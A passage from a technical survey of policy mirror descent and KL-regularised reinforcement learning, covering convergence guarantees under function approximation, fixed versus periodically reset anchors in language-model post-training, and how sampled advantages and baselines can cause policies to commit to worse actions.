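They also compare their result with the guarantee for direct policy iteration, which evaluates a policy and then fits a classifier to its greedy actions without mixing. The mismatch coefficient in that guarantee covers the states reachable by any policy. If the first action can lead to any of N states, this coefficient grows at least in proportion to N, while local search needs to cover only the states that the best policy visits. Direct policy iteration has the advantage that its classifier can use deterministic policies alone, which may make its greedy error smaller.

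### Classes closed under policy improvement

If G = 0 and training can start in every state, Scherrer and Geist's theorem implies that every exact local optimum is globally optimal. G = 0 requires the class to contain, for each of its policies π, a policy that takes an action with the highest Q_π in every state. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, call this property closure under policy improvement and show that it is also useful for classes that are not convex. Their theorem adds a condition on the one-step problem of choosing the parameters that do best against the current Q_π, with states weighted by how often π visits them. Under some regularity conditions, if gradient methods cannot get stuck at a suboptimal point in this one-step problem, they cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy in the full problem.

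Closure under policy improvement is weaker than containing every policy, but stronger than containing the best one. Bhandari and Russo illustrate the difference with two states, left and right, and a shared probability of choosing right. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right costs nothing, and switching costs 2. When the discount factor is above 1/2, always choosing right is optimal, but a policy that starts with a small probability of choosing right converges to always choosing left. The greedy improvement on "always left" is to stay in the current state, which no single shared probability can do. The problem with s and t has the same structure, because the improvement on "always L" is L in s and R in t.

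Sharing parameters does no harm when the same parameters are best in every state. Bhandari and Russo's main example is linear quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and costs are quadratic. A linear policy multiplies the state by a matrix θ to get the action. Its greedy improvement is also linear, with one new matrix that gives the greedy action in every state. Threshold policies for deciding when to stop, such as accepting the first offer above a given price, are also closed under improvement, but not under mixture. Averaging the action probabilities of two such policies gives a policy that randomly accepts or rejects offers between the two thresholds.

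Bhandari and Russo make weaker assumptions for problems with a fixed number of steps. If each step has its own parameters, they require only that the class contains an optimal policy and that the one-step problems satisfy a condition. In the two-state example, s always comes first and t second, so separate parameters for the two steps would remove the trap.

These results describe where gradient methods can stop. To obtain convergence rates, Bhandari and Russo strengthen the one-step condition to gradient dominance, which bounds the distance from the optimum by the size of the available first-order improvement.

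### Convex classes with variational gradient dominance

*Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* gives rates for mirror descent itself. It combines convexity with variational gradient dominance, which requires constants C and ε₀ such that every policy π in the class satisfies

J_best − J(π) ≤ C · max_π′ ⟨∇J(π), π′ − π⟩ + ε₀

Here J_best is the highest expected reward within the class, and the inner product is the initial rate at which expected reward improves as π moves towards π′. If no such move helps, the expected reward of π must be within ε₀ of J_best.

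In the two-state example, the slope of J is zero at p = 0.25, where J has its lowest value of 0.4375. So ε₀ must be at least 0.5625, which makes the guarantee empty for the class as a whole. However, the proof uses the inequality only at the policies that the algorithm visits. For p above 0.25, the inequality holds with ε₀ = 0 and

C = (0.5 + p)/(2p − 0.5)

This is 8 at p = 0.3 and 2 at p = 0.5. If we ignore exploration, an algorithm that starts at p = 0.3 only increases p, so C = 8 is enough for the whole run.

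With exact advantages and exact updates, the paper proves that the gap to the best member after K updates shrinks at least as fast as K^(−2/3) with a squared Euclidean penalty and K^(−2/7) with the KL penalty. Apart from the floor ε₀, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 32 times as many updates with the Euclidean penalty and about 3,200 times as many with the KL penalty. The bounds depend on the number of states only through C.

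The exponents come from exploration. The theorem requires every policy to choose a uniformly random action with probability e. The proof approximates J by a linear function at the current policy and measures the error by squared distance, weighted by how often the current policy visits each state. A rarely visited state has almost no weight, but a small change to the policy in other states can make it important. Exploration limits this effect, and the error bound grows only as 1/√e. The step size must be proportional to √e, so the optimisation error is of order 1/(K√e). Exploration itself adds an error of order e. The two errors are of the same order when e = K^(−2/3), which gives the Euclidean rate.

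The KL penalty adds a difficulty because the slope of log x is 1/x. When probabilities can be as small as order e, the gradient of the negative entropy can change 1/e times as fast as the probabilities. This factor enters the proof squared, so the optimisation error becomes 1/(K e^(5/2)), and the balance is at e = K^(−2/7). The slower rate comes from this proof technique and does not show that the KL update itself is slower.

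The paper shows that gradient dominance can hold without closure, using a problem with log-linear policies. In the central state, actions u and b lead to two different outer states. In either outer state, repeating the previous action costs 1, changing it costs 0, and both actions lead back to the centre. The features are the same in every state, so the policy chooses u with the same probability α everywhere. The action in the outer state therefore repeats the previous one with probability α² + (1 − α)², which is convex in α and lowest at α = 1/2. Gradient dominance therefore holds with C = 1 and no error term, while existing bounds based on closure allow an error larger than the highest possible cost.

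The theorem requires a convex class, and log-linear classes are usually not convex. The class in this example is convex only because its features do not distinguish between states, so each policy is described by a single shared probability α, and the average of two values of α is another allowed value. The class would not be convex if the policy instead chose u with odds e^θ in one state and e^(2θ) in another. In that case, θ = 0 gives probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and θ = log 3 gives (0.75, 0.9). Their average is (0.625, 0.7), which is outside the class because the only member with 0.625 in the first state has 0.735 in the second. The example is valid, but it does not show that the theorem applies to log-linear policies in general.

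The same problem also shows a use for the penalty that tabular theory does not. In the tabular case with exact advantages, policy iteration converges at least as fast as the guaranteed rate for the KL update. In this problem, if α is above 1/2, the best one-step response within the class is α = 0, and the best response to that is α = 1. Policy iteration then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while a penalised update with a small enough step size converges to 1/2.

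### Conflicts between states in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot run new policies. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, study KL-penalised updates in this setting and call the conflict between states "contextual coupling". Their regret weights each state by how often a comparator policy visits it, and the algorithm has no access to these frequencies. If every state has its own update, the regret is small in each state and therefore small under any weighting. With shared parameters, the algorithm must favour some states over others, and it can base that choice only on the state frequencies in the data.

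The usual assumption is coverage, which means that the comparator visits each state–action pair at most C times as often as the data do, for some fixed C. (This C is unrelated to the constant in gradient dominance.) Under coverage, an error that is never negative and has a small average over the data also has a small average over the comparator's visits. Scherrer and Geist's proof used non-negativity in the same way. Shortfalls against a fixed comparator can be negative, like the −0.24 above, so they may cancel in the average over the data but still add up over the comparator's visits.

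Li and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result with two one-step problems. Both have states 1 and 2, and two actions with rewards of 0 and 1. The policy takes the better action with probability q in state 1 and 1 − q in state 2, so improving it in one state always makes it worse in the other. The data contain all four state–action pairs equally often. Every episode starts in state 1 in the first problem and in state 2 in the second. In each problem, the comparator takes the better action with probability 3/4 in the starting state.

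The proof covers any "local" update, one that depends only on the parameters so far and on statistics of the data such as action values and policy probabilities. These statistics are identical in the two problems, so a local update produces the same sequence of policies in both. Whatever q is, the two expected rewards sum to 1, while the comparators' rewards sum to 1.5. The shortfalls therefore sum to 0.5 in every round. In at least one problem the average shortfall is at least 1/4, however long training lasts, even with unlimited data and exact action values. Li and colleagues prove that the KL-penalised update is local when it averages over the states in the data.

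One objection is that an algorithm would normally be given the starting state, and that no policy could have produced this data from either starting state. Li and colleagues answer with a longer problem that has a known starting state and data from an actual policy. Their update stays at its initial policy, which earns 1.5, while the comparator earns 1.6875. This result is narrower because it holds only for deterministic updates that treat θ and −θ symmetrically and start at θ = 0, where the data favour neither direction.

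Another option is to reweight the data to match the current policy's visits. Li and colleagues note that this either has high variance or usually requires data that cover every policy. Reweighting would solve the one-step problems, where visits do not depend on the policy, but it would not help in the example with s and t, which already used the current policy's exact visits.

Their own solution is to assume compatible function approximation. This means that in each round a single vector v satisfies

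A_k(s, a) = vᵀ∇log π_k(a|s)

for all states and actions. Moving the parameters along v then changes the log-probabilities, to first order, just as exponential reweighting would in every state. The impossibility example violates the condition because it needs v = 1 in state 1 and v = −1 in state 2. With a softmax score for R, the problem with s and t needs v = p − 0.5 in s and v = 1 in t, which is impossible for any probability p.

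The assumption need only hold approximately. Li and colleagues prove that average regret is at most a term of order 1/√K plus the average mismatch between the two sides of the equation, weighted by the comparator's visits. They find v by least squares on the data, as in natural policy gradient. Because squared errors are never negative, coverage now lets the error in the data bound this mismatch, and a mean squared error of δ in the data adds at most √(Cδ) to the regret. When log-linear policies and the estimated action values use the same features, the error is zero and the least-squares step is the same as the KL-penalised update.

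A second method minimises the worst average mismatch over all reweightings of the data that coverage allows. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in this average, so the method's error term is never larger than √(Cδ), but it needs a good estimate of C. Both methods return a mixture that picks one policy from the sequence at random for each episode, so neither needs the policy class to be closed under mixture.

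### Very wide networks and general parameterisations

Liu and colleagues avoid the conflict because their wide networks can follow the unrestricted update in every state. Their analysis keeps the weights near their random initial values, where a very wide two-layer network is almost linear in its weights and has a rich set of features. Fitting the network to a target is then close to an ordinary least-squares problem, which stochastic gradient descent provably solves.

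The required network size is far from practical. To achieve the 1/√K rate, where K is the number of rounds, the width of the policy network must grow as K⁶ and the number of gradient steps per round as K³. With 100 rounds, K⁶ is 10¹², before the other factors in the formula. The network for action values needs a width of only order K². The policy network must be wider because it stores a running average of past action values, which the policy multiplies by a factor proportional to the number of rounds so far. An error in fitting the average therefore counts up to K times as much as an error in the latest action values.

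The theorem also assumes finitely many actions and that the network's function class contains the action values of every policy. The required widths depend on density ratios between the optimal policy and the policies seen in training, so poor coverage requires even wider networks. The bound applies to the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last.

*A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) extends the approach to other parameterised functions and other Bregman divergences. The gradient of the mirror map, the convex function that defines the divergence, converts probabilities into scores. For the KL, these scores are log-probabilities, up to a constant. The algorithm fits a function by regression to the scores that the unrestricted update would produce, then converts the fitted scores back into probabilities.

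*Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* states the assumptions behind such a guarantee. The regression error must be small on the states and actions the current policy visits. Those visits must also represent the states and actions of the current, next and optimal policies well, and the optimal policy must not visit any state far more often than the current policy does.

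The example with s and t shows why a small regression error is not enough. Suppose the fitted function assigns each action the same value in both states. At p = 0.2, the best fit to the action values has a mean squared error of 0.046, and the optimal policy's share of steps in t is 3 times the current policy's. At p = 0.01, the error is only 0.0025, but the optimal policy's share is about 50 times the current policy's. The error falls as the policy gets stuck because the policy hardly ever visits t, where the fit is wrong.

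A larger network does not necessarily satisfy these assumptions better. As the same paper points out, extra capacity adds new policies to the class, and the class must also represent their improvements. The class of all policies is always closed under improvement, but in a large environment a network of reasonable size cannot come close to representing that class.

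## Penalising distance from the previous policy or from a fixed one

The convergence bounds so far assume a moving anchor, meaning that each KL penalty measures distance from the previous policy. Many algorithms, especially for language models, instead keep the same anchor throughout training. Both kinds are called "KL-regularised", but a moving anchor limits the size of each step without changing the goal, whereas a fixed anchor changes the goal because the best policy under the penalty no longer has the highest possible expected reward.

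### The goal under a fixed anchor

Let π_ref be the fixed anchor and β the weight of its penalty. In a bandit, the objective is J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is the same problem as a single KL-penalised update with η = 1/β, so the solution is the anchor reweighted by exp(reward/β):

π_β(a) = π_ref(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z

In the earlier bandit with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the optimum for a uniform fixed anchor and β = 1 has an average reward of 0.66, and further training cannot improve on it. With a moving anchor and η = 1, the first exact update gives the same policy, but the average reaches 0.96 after five updates and tends to 1. After k exact updates, the policy is the fixed-anchor optimum for β = 1/(kη). Moving the anchor therefore has the same effect as keeping it fixed and lowering the penalty's weight each round.

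With several states, the objective subtracts β times the discounted KL at each state visited. The optimal policy in state s is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ), where Q now includes later penalties as well as later rewards.

Entropy regularisation is the special case of a uniform anchor. If H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy in a state, then

KL(π ‖ uniform) = log|A| − H(π)

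Penalising the distance from the uniform policy is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, apart from a constant.

### Geometric convergence to the penalised optimum

An algorithm can use both anchors at once. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse updates that maximise, in every state,

E_π[Q_k(s, ·)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_k)

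Here β and η are separate numbers: β determines the goal, and η determines how fast the policy approaches it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−w) · [ π_ref exp(Q_k/β) ]^w, where w = ηβ/(1 + ηβ)

The new policy is a normalised geometric average of the old policy and the policy that would be optimal if the current action values did not change, with weight w on the second. In a bandit the action values do not change, so the second policy is the optimum. Each update then multiplies every difference in log-probability from the optimum by 1 − w, up to normalisation.

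With several states, the action values change as the policy changes, which slows convergence. Zhan and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the error in the action values by 1 − w(1−γ), for any η and any convex penalty. With γ = 0.9, reducing the error tenfold takes 253 updates if ηβ = 0.1, 45 if ηβ = 1, and 22 as η grows without limit.

Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had already proved this rate for the entropy case in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*. They described the update as a natural policy gradient step, which is equivalent for tabular softmax policies. They also showed that with the largest step size they allow, convergence speeds up near the optimum, and the number of further updates needed to reach an error of ε grows only with log log(1/ε).

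Without a fixed anchor, a constant η guarantees only the 1/K rate given earlier. A fixed anchor that gives every action positive probability keeps the log-odds between good and bad actions finite at the optimum.

These rates assume tabular policies. For log-linear policies, *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a geometric rate, up to an approximation error, under extra conditions on the features and on how well the visited states cover those that matter. Errors in the estimated action values also leave an error that more iterations don't remove. In the limit of large η, if every estimate is within δ of the true value, Zhan and colleagues bound this remaining error by 2γδ/(1−γ)², which is 180δ for γ = 0.9.

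### How far the penalised optimum falls short

Let P(π) be the expected discounted sum of KL(π ‖ π_ref) along a run of π. It is never negative, and π_β maximises J − βP, so

J(π_β) ≥ J(π_β) − βP(π_β) ≥ J(π*) − βP(π*)

The penalised optimum therefore falls short of the best expected reward by at most βP(π*). For a uniform anchor, the shortfall is at most β log|A|/(1−γ). In a bandit whose anchor chooses an optimal action with probability p, it is at most β log(1/p).

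Cen and colleagues contrast their log(1/ε) count of updates with the 1/ε count for the unpenalised method, and suggest that entropy regularisation may speed up convergence. But ε is the distance to a different optimum in each count. With γ = 0.9 and ten actions, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 only if β is at most 0.0043. If η = 1, every tenfold reduction in the remaining error then takes about 5,300 updates, while the unpenalised method needs 1,231 updates in total for the same guarantee on reward. A larger η makes the penalised method much faster, but large steps also give geometric rates without a fixed penalty.

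In practice, the two penalties can nonetheless partly replace each other. *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* (2025) tested 784 combinations of weights on four small tasks, with more than 500,000 training runs across all its experiments. When the weight on one penalty was low, performance depended mainly on the other, and training failed when both weights were too low. Keeping the weights constant often worked better than adapting them during training. The runs used neural networks with estimated action values, so none of the exact rates above apply to them.

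### How ordinary gradient ascent can lose the best response

Language-model training usually takes ordinary gradient steps instead of exact or natural-gradient ones. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary steps can be extremely slow under a fixed anchor, even with a single state, tabular softmax policies and exact gradients.

They treat a prompt as a state and a complete response as one action. Training starts from a base model, which is also the fixed anchor. They measure its quality by C, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of an optimal response. With C = 6, it takes six attempts on average to get an optimal response from the base model. Their example has a single prompt and depends on the target accuracy ε:

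| Response | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε useless responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

Without a penalty, an ordinary gradient step changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. At the start, the best response and the runner-up both beat the average reward by about 0.5, but the runner-up is twice as likely, so its score rises twice as fast. Each useless response is so rare that its score hardly changes. Soon, most of the change in the policy comes from the runner-up's rising score, which lowers the probabilities of both the best response and the useless ones. Average reward keeps increasing because the useless responses are becoming less likely.

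This leaves a policy that almost always gives the runner-up. The policy misses the target because it is about 3ε short of the maximum. To reach the target, it must make the best response at least as likely as the runner-up. But the best response now beats the average by only about 3ε, and its gradient is also multiplied by its tiny probability. The number of steps needed to recover is roughly inversely proportional to that probability.

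Huang and colleagues prove that, for a learning rate a of at most 0.2 and ε of at most 1/64, reaching the target and staying there takes at least

exp( 1/(4√ε) ) / (630 a √ε)

gradient steps, whatever the weight of the penalty. At a = 0.2 and ε = 0.0001, that is 57 billion steps, and along the way the probability of the best response falls below one in ten billion. With no penalty at all, the lower bound is larger still, with 1/(16ε) in the exponent.

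The theorem matters less in practice. At ε = 0.01, the first bound is less than one step. The potential loss is also small, because the stuck policy for ε = 0.0001 already earns about 0.9997. Still, the theorem shows that a good starting point and rising reward do not guarantee efficient learning. Earlier exponential lower bounds, such as the one by Li, Wei and colleagues, relied on problems with many states.

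### Why the fixed penalty acts too late

One might expect the penalty to protect the best response, since the base model chooses it a sixth of the time. The penalty does replace each reward in the gradient with

r(a) − β log( π(a)/π_ref(a) )

which gives a bonus to any response that has become rarer than in the base model. The difficulty is that β must be small. In this example, training can stay within ε of the maximum only if β is at most 3ε/log 4, because otherwise the penalised optimum itself misses the target.

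For ε = 0.0001, that limit is 0.00022. If the probability of the best response falls a billionfold, the logarithm is about 21, and the bonus adds less than 0.005 to the reward. The gradient then multiplies this bonus by a probability of about 10^(−10). A much larger β would counteract the collapse, but it would also keep the policy near the base model. With β = 1, the penalised optimum has a reward of only about 0.73.

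The collapse comes from combining a weak fixed penalty with ordinary gradients. Exact mirror-descent steps on the same objective avoid it. Starting from π_ref, they produce policies proportional to π_ref exp(cr), where c rises from 0 to 1/β, so the probability of the best response never falls.

### Resetting the anchor

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to reset the anchor to the latest policy at regular intervals. They call the scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. Each round works as follows:

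1. Set the anchor to the current policy π_t.
2. Take gradient steps towards the maximum of J(π) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t), with η small enough to keep the target close to π_t.
3. Make the result π_{t+1}, and start the next round.

The strong penalty makes each round easy, because the target and the starting policy give every response similar probabilities. It does not limit the final reward, because each round starts from the policy the previous round produced.

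If every round were exact, the policy after t rounds would be proportional to π_base exp(tηr). The probability of an optimal response would never fall, and

J* − J(π_t) ≤ log(C)/(ηt)

This follows from the fast bandit bound described earlier. The comparator is the base model restricted to optimal responses. If the base model responds optimally to a prompt with probability p, the comparator's KL from the base model on that prompt is log(1/p). The average of log(1/p) over prompts is at most log C.

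Using C instead of the number of actions, |A|, matters for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, log|A| is about 11,500, while log C is about 1.8 if C = 6.

Huang and colleagues compared a fixed anchor with one that is reset periodically, using a modified bandit with rewards of 1 and 0.8, plus 100 useless responses. The base model gave the best response one time in 16. Ordinary gradient ascent with a fixed anchor took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the anchor every 100 steps cut this to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 steps cut it to 520. They chose the numbers to make the collapse easy to see, so the size of the speed-up may differ on other problems.

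### How accurate each round must be

Gradient steps only approximate each round's target, and errors can accumulate. Write q_t for the exact target in round t. Huang and colleagues prove that if every one of T rounds satisfies

KL(π_{t+1} ‖ q_t) ≤ 1 / ( 64 C T² log(eT) )

then the final policy is within log(2C)/(ηT) of the maximum expected reward. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model does.

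With C = 6, η = 1 and a target of ε = 0.01, the number of rounds must be at least log(12)/0.01 ≈ 248.5, so 249 rounds are enough. Exact updates would need 180. The inexact version also requires each round to be accurate enough that the KL to the target is below 6.4 × 10^(−9).

The tolerance has to be this strict because the best response may be rare. For one prompt, let p_t be the probability of an optimal response in round t. Exact reweighting cannot lower it, and the approximation error in round s can lower its square root by at most the square root of that round's KL error. Hence

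√p_t ≥ √p_0 − Σ_{s<t} √( KL(π_{s+1} ‖ q_s) )

In the numerical example, the sum is at most 5% of √p_0, so with a single prompt, p_t stays above 90% of its initial value.

As shown earlier, the error allowance in Hsu and colleagues' theorem can be large even when the policy is close to the maximum of the penalised objective. The condition Huang and colleagues use is easier to check, because the gap to that maximum equals KL(π ‖ q_t)/η when the target is in the policy class.

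### A guarantee for PPO without clipping

Their result for the algorithm they call PPO-NoClip is the closest to PPO. In each round, the algorithm samples a batch of responses from the current policy and takes several gradient steps on the reverse-KL surrogate, using probability ratios but no clipping. It then resets the anchor. (They also analyse a clipped variant that keeps the KL penalty.)

The guarantee assumes log-linear policies and rewards that are linear in the same features. The class is then closed under reweighting, so the proof does not need closure under mixture. The same change in θ is right for every prompt, so sharing parameters causes no conflict between prompts. Huang and colleagues show that the linearity condition is also necessary, up to a constant that may differ between prompts, because without it the exact target is outside the class.

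Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's parameter vector. With η = 1/B, the algorithm comes within ε of the maximum with high probability. The number of gradient steps grows as CB³/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of samples is larger by a factor of about the number of features. This η keeps every probability ratio below a fixed constant during a round, which prevents the flat regions where ordinary gradient ascent gets stuck.

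As ε shrinks, a bound that grows as 1/ε³ eventually becomes smaller than an exponential one, but it is not smaller at every ε. At ε = 0.0001, 1/ε³ is 10^12, which is more than the 57 billion steps in the lower bound for the fixed anchor. At half that ε, the fixed-anchor bound is hundreds of times larger than 1/ε³. The guarantee therefore describes how the number of steps grows with accuracy, and it is little help in predicting how many steps an ordinary training run will take.

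The assumption describes training on top of a base model's frozen features. In practice, developers usually update the features too, and the reward may not be linear in them. The theory also covers only problems with one action per prompt, so it does not apply to a model that calls tools or interacts with an environment over many steps.

### Squared-loss updates

An algorithm can also approximate the reweighted target by regression. Taking logarithms of the formula for the target gives

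(1/η) log( q_t(y)/π_t(y) ) = r(y) − b

where y is a response and b = (1/η) log E[exp(ηr)], averaged over responses from π_t. An algorithm can therefore sample responses from π_t and fit the left-hand side to the right by least squares. The loss has no explicit KL penalty, but π_t still acts as the anchor because it appears in the denominator.

The language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained with this method. Because b is unknown, K2's training method uses the average reward of the sampled responses instead, which is always at most b. For the uniform policy in the three-action bandit, the average reward is 0.5, and b is 0.582 when η = 1. At η = 0.1 the difference is only 0.008.

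Using the average adds KL(π_t ‖ π)²/η² to the loss, so even a perfect fit may stay closer to the old policy than the exact update would. A smaller η reduces this bias but requires more rounds. For log-linear policies, Huang and colleagues prove that the numbers of gradient steps and samples then grow as 1/ε^3.5. Estimating b from about 1/ε extra responses per prompt brings the gradient steps back to 1/ε³ but raises the samples to 1/ε⁴. A third method, a variant of the Rebel algorithm, fits the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so b cancels and both numbers grow as 1/ε³.

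One advantage of the average reward is that it makes the loss convex in the parameters when the policies are log-linear. The PPO-NoClip objective has only a local version of this property.

### Which training methods reset the anchor

According to Huang and colleagues, Kimi K1.5 and K2 use the current policy as the anchor for each batch. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reinforcement-learning runs, resets its anchor periodically, as does the recipe for DeepSeek-R1. ProRL's developers added resets because the penalty for leaving a fixed anchor could come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

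Other methods, including A*-PO, SPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), keep the initial model as the anchor. A*-PO and SPO use squared losses similar to Kimi's, while DPO learns from comparisons between pairs of responses. Online versions of DPO draw responses from the current policy but still measure distance from the initial model. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero have no KL penalty.

A fixed anchor is useful when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, because the penalty then limits how far training can exploit that model's errors. A policy with a lower measured reward may be better in this case. Resetting the anchor removes the limit unless training stops early. With exact updates and one action per prompt, stopping after t rounds gives the same policy as a fixed penalty with β = 1/(tη).

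Methods that reset the anchor often take only one to four gradient steps per batch. Huang and colleagues recommend solving each round more accurately to stop errors from accumulating. In their bandit experiment, however, 10 steps per round reached the target sooner than 1, 5, 50 or 100.

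## What changes when advantages are estimated from samples

The bounds so far assume that the algorithm has the true advantage of every action. In training, it receives rewards only for the actions that the current policy takes, so a batch may give no direct information about good actions that the policy rarely tries.

### One update that misses the best action

The sampled surrogate averages the probability ratio times the advantage over N draws. If action a appears N_a times, maximising this surrogate is the same as using the exact objective with

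estimated advantage of a = (N_a/N) × (average observed advantage of a) / π_old(a)

An action outside the batch gets an estimate of zero. Dividing by π_old(a) is a form of importance weighting. It counts rare actions more heavily, which makes the estimate correct on average but gives it high variance. With one draw per round, an action with reward 1 and probability 0.001 gets an estimate of 1,000 about once in a thousand rounds and zero otherwise.

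In the bandit with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, a uniform policy and η = 1, two draws miss the best action with probability 4/9. If they give one reward of 0 and one of 0.5, and the algorithm subtracts the batch average of 0.25 from both, the advantage estimates for the three actions are −0.375, 0.375 and 0. The corresponding factors are 0.687, 1.455 and 1, which sum to 3.142. The best action's factor of 1 leaves its weight unchanged, but rescaling lowers its probability from 0.333 to 1/3.142, or 0.318.

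The number subtracted from every observed reward is called a baseline. It has no effect on exact updates, but here it shifts only the actions in the batch:

| Baseline | Estimates | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0.243, 0.514, 0.243 |
| 0.25 (batch average) | −0.375, 0.375, 0 | 0.219, 0.463, 0.318 |
| 1 | −1.5, −0.75, 0 | 0.132, 0.279, 0.590 |
| Exact advantages | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.186, 0.307, 0.506 |

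Because the exponential is convex, the normalising factor is at least exp(η × the batch's average advantage). If that average is zero or more, every action absent from the batch loses probability, unless all the estimates are equal. Subtracting the batch average from each estimate makes the new average zero, so the average meets this condition.

This error enters the convergence theorem through α, the allowance for inexact updates. With the batch average as baseline, α must be at least log(0.506/0.318), about 0.46, even if the optimiser solves the sampled problem perfectly. A smaller η does not shrink the α/η term in the bound, because missing an action with advantage A makes α about ηA, which keeps the term near A. Larger batches make a miss less likely. With 100 equally likely actions, 100 draws miss the best one 37% of the time, and 459 draws miss it 1% of the time. But as Hsu and colleagues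 point out, covering every action in every state is impractical when there are many states.

### What remains of the regret bound

Charging this α to every round is too pessimistic, because the errors in importance-weighted estimates average out. The regret proof allows arbitrary payoffs, so it can use the estimates themselves. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, each round draws one action, and the baseline is 1. No estimate is then positive, so the inequality e^x ≤ 1 + x + x² holds however large the importance weights are. The mean squared estimate under the current policy is at most |A| on average, and the bound becomes

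average expected shortfall ≤ η|A| + log|A|/(ηK)

The best η gives a bound of 2√(|A| log|A|/K), which is √|A| times the bound for exact payoffs. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are 0.43 and 0.043. This is essentially the analysis of the bandit algorithm EXP3.

The result applies to an average over rounds and random draws. With a fixed η, its first term does not shrink. The result also depends on the baseline, because with a baseline of 0 a rare action can produce a very large positive exponent, and the inequality no longer holds.

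### Committing too early

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) shows how harmful a low baseline can be. Its example is a bandit with two actions, whose rewards are fixed at 1 and 0. The algorithm is natural policy gradient on softmax scores, which here is the same as the KL-penalised update, with one importance-weighted draw per round. If the baseline is −1, both rewards exceed it, so whichever action the policy draws becomes more likely.

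Let p be the probability of the better action. Each draw of the worse action lowers the log-odds of the better one by η/(1 − p). If η = 1 and p starts at 0.5, repeated draws of the worse action raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.881, 0.958, 0.985 and so on. The product of the whole sequence is about 0.41, so about 41% of runs never try the better action. Chung and colleagues proved that the probability of never trying the better action is positive for every negative baseline and every constant step size. In their experiments, the share of runs that got stuck rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased.

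*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to any number of actions. With positive rewards and no baseline, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of converging to any given action, however bad. This also holds for batches of any fixed size.

The explanation uses the "committal rate", which measures how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the policy draws that action every time. Under natural policy gradient, the total probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially. Its sum over all rounds is finite, so there is a positive chance that the policy never draws another action. Under plain softmax policy gradient, this probability shrinks only as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. The sum is then infinite, so the policy eventually draws another action.

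This reverses the ranking from the exact case, where natural policy gradient was much faster. Mei and colleagues proved a trade-off for algorithms that commit equally fast to the best action and to some worse one, and for which drawing the best action never hurts. Such an algorithm cannot both converge to the best policy with probability 1 and have a positive chance of converging faster than 1/t.

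They suggest that this is why TRPO and PPO are sensitive to random seeds. The theorem does not cover those algorithms directly, because they use baselines and limit their updates, and it also assumes rewards without noise. Running several copies and keeping the best reduces the risk of failure. If each run fails 41% of the time, six independent runs all fail less than 1% of the time.

### Baselines and exploration that restore convergence

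Chung and colleagues showed that high variance cannot fully explain why a policy gets trapped on a worse action. In the two-action bandit, a baseline of 1 − p removes the variance entirely. Baselines equally far above and below this value produce equal variance, but the policy can get trapped on the worse action only when the baseline is more than 1 below 1 − p.

In a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of failing to converge to the best action. That baseline can fall below 0.7, and then drawing the second action reinforces it. Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees convergence despite its higher variance, because every draw makes the best action more likely. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly the rewards of the two best actions.

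A more common baseline is the policy's expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline restores convergence with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t, although the variance remains unbounded. As the policy concentrates on one action, the baseline approaches that action's reward, so sampling the action again hardly reinforces it.

With noisy rewards, the proof uses a step size proportional to the drawn action's probability times the gap between its mean reward and the baseline. The probability cancels the importance weight, which prevents rare actions from causing huge updates. But this step size requires the exact mean reward of the drawn action and the exact value of the policy, which a trained value network can only approximate. The convergence rate also includes a constant that becomes very large if the best action's probability ever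 gets close to zero.

Another remedy is to collect data with a separate behaviour policy. Chung and colleagues proved convergence in probability for any bounded baseline if the behaviour policy gives every action a probability of at least e_t in round t, and t·e_t² grows without limit. Letting e_t fall as t^(−1/4) satisfies this condition, as does choosing a fixed share of actions uniformly at random. If e_t falls, it must fall more slowly than t^(−1/2), whereas in the two-action example the better action's probability falls exponentially.

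### Plain policy gradient and its step size

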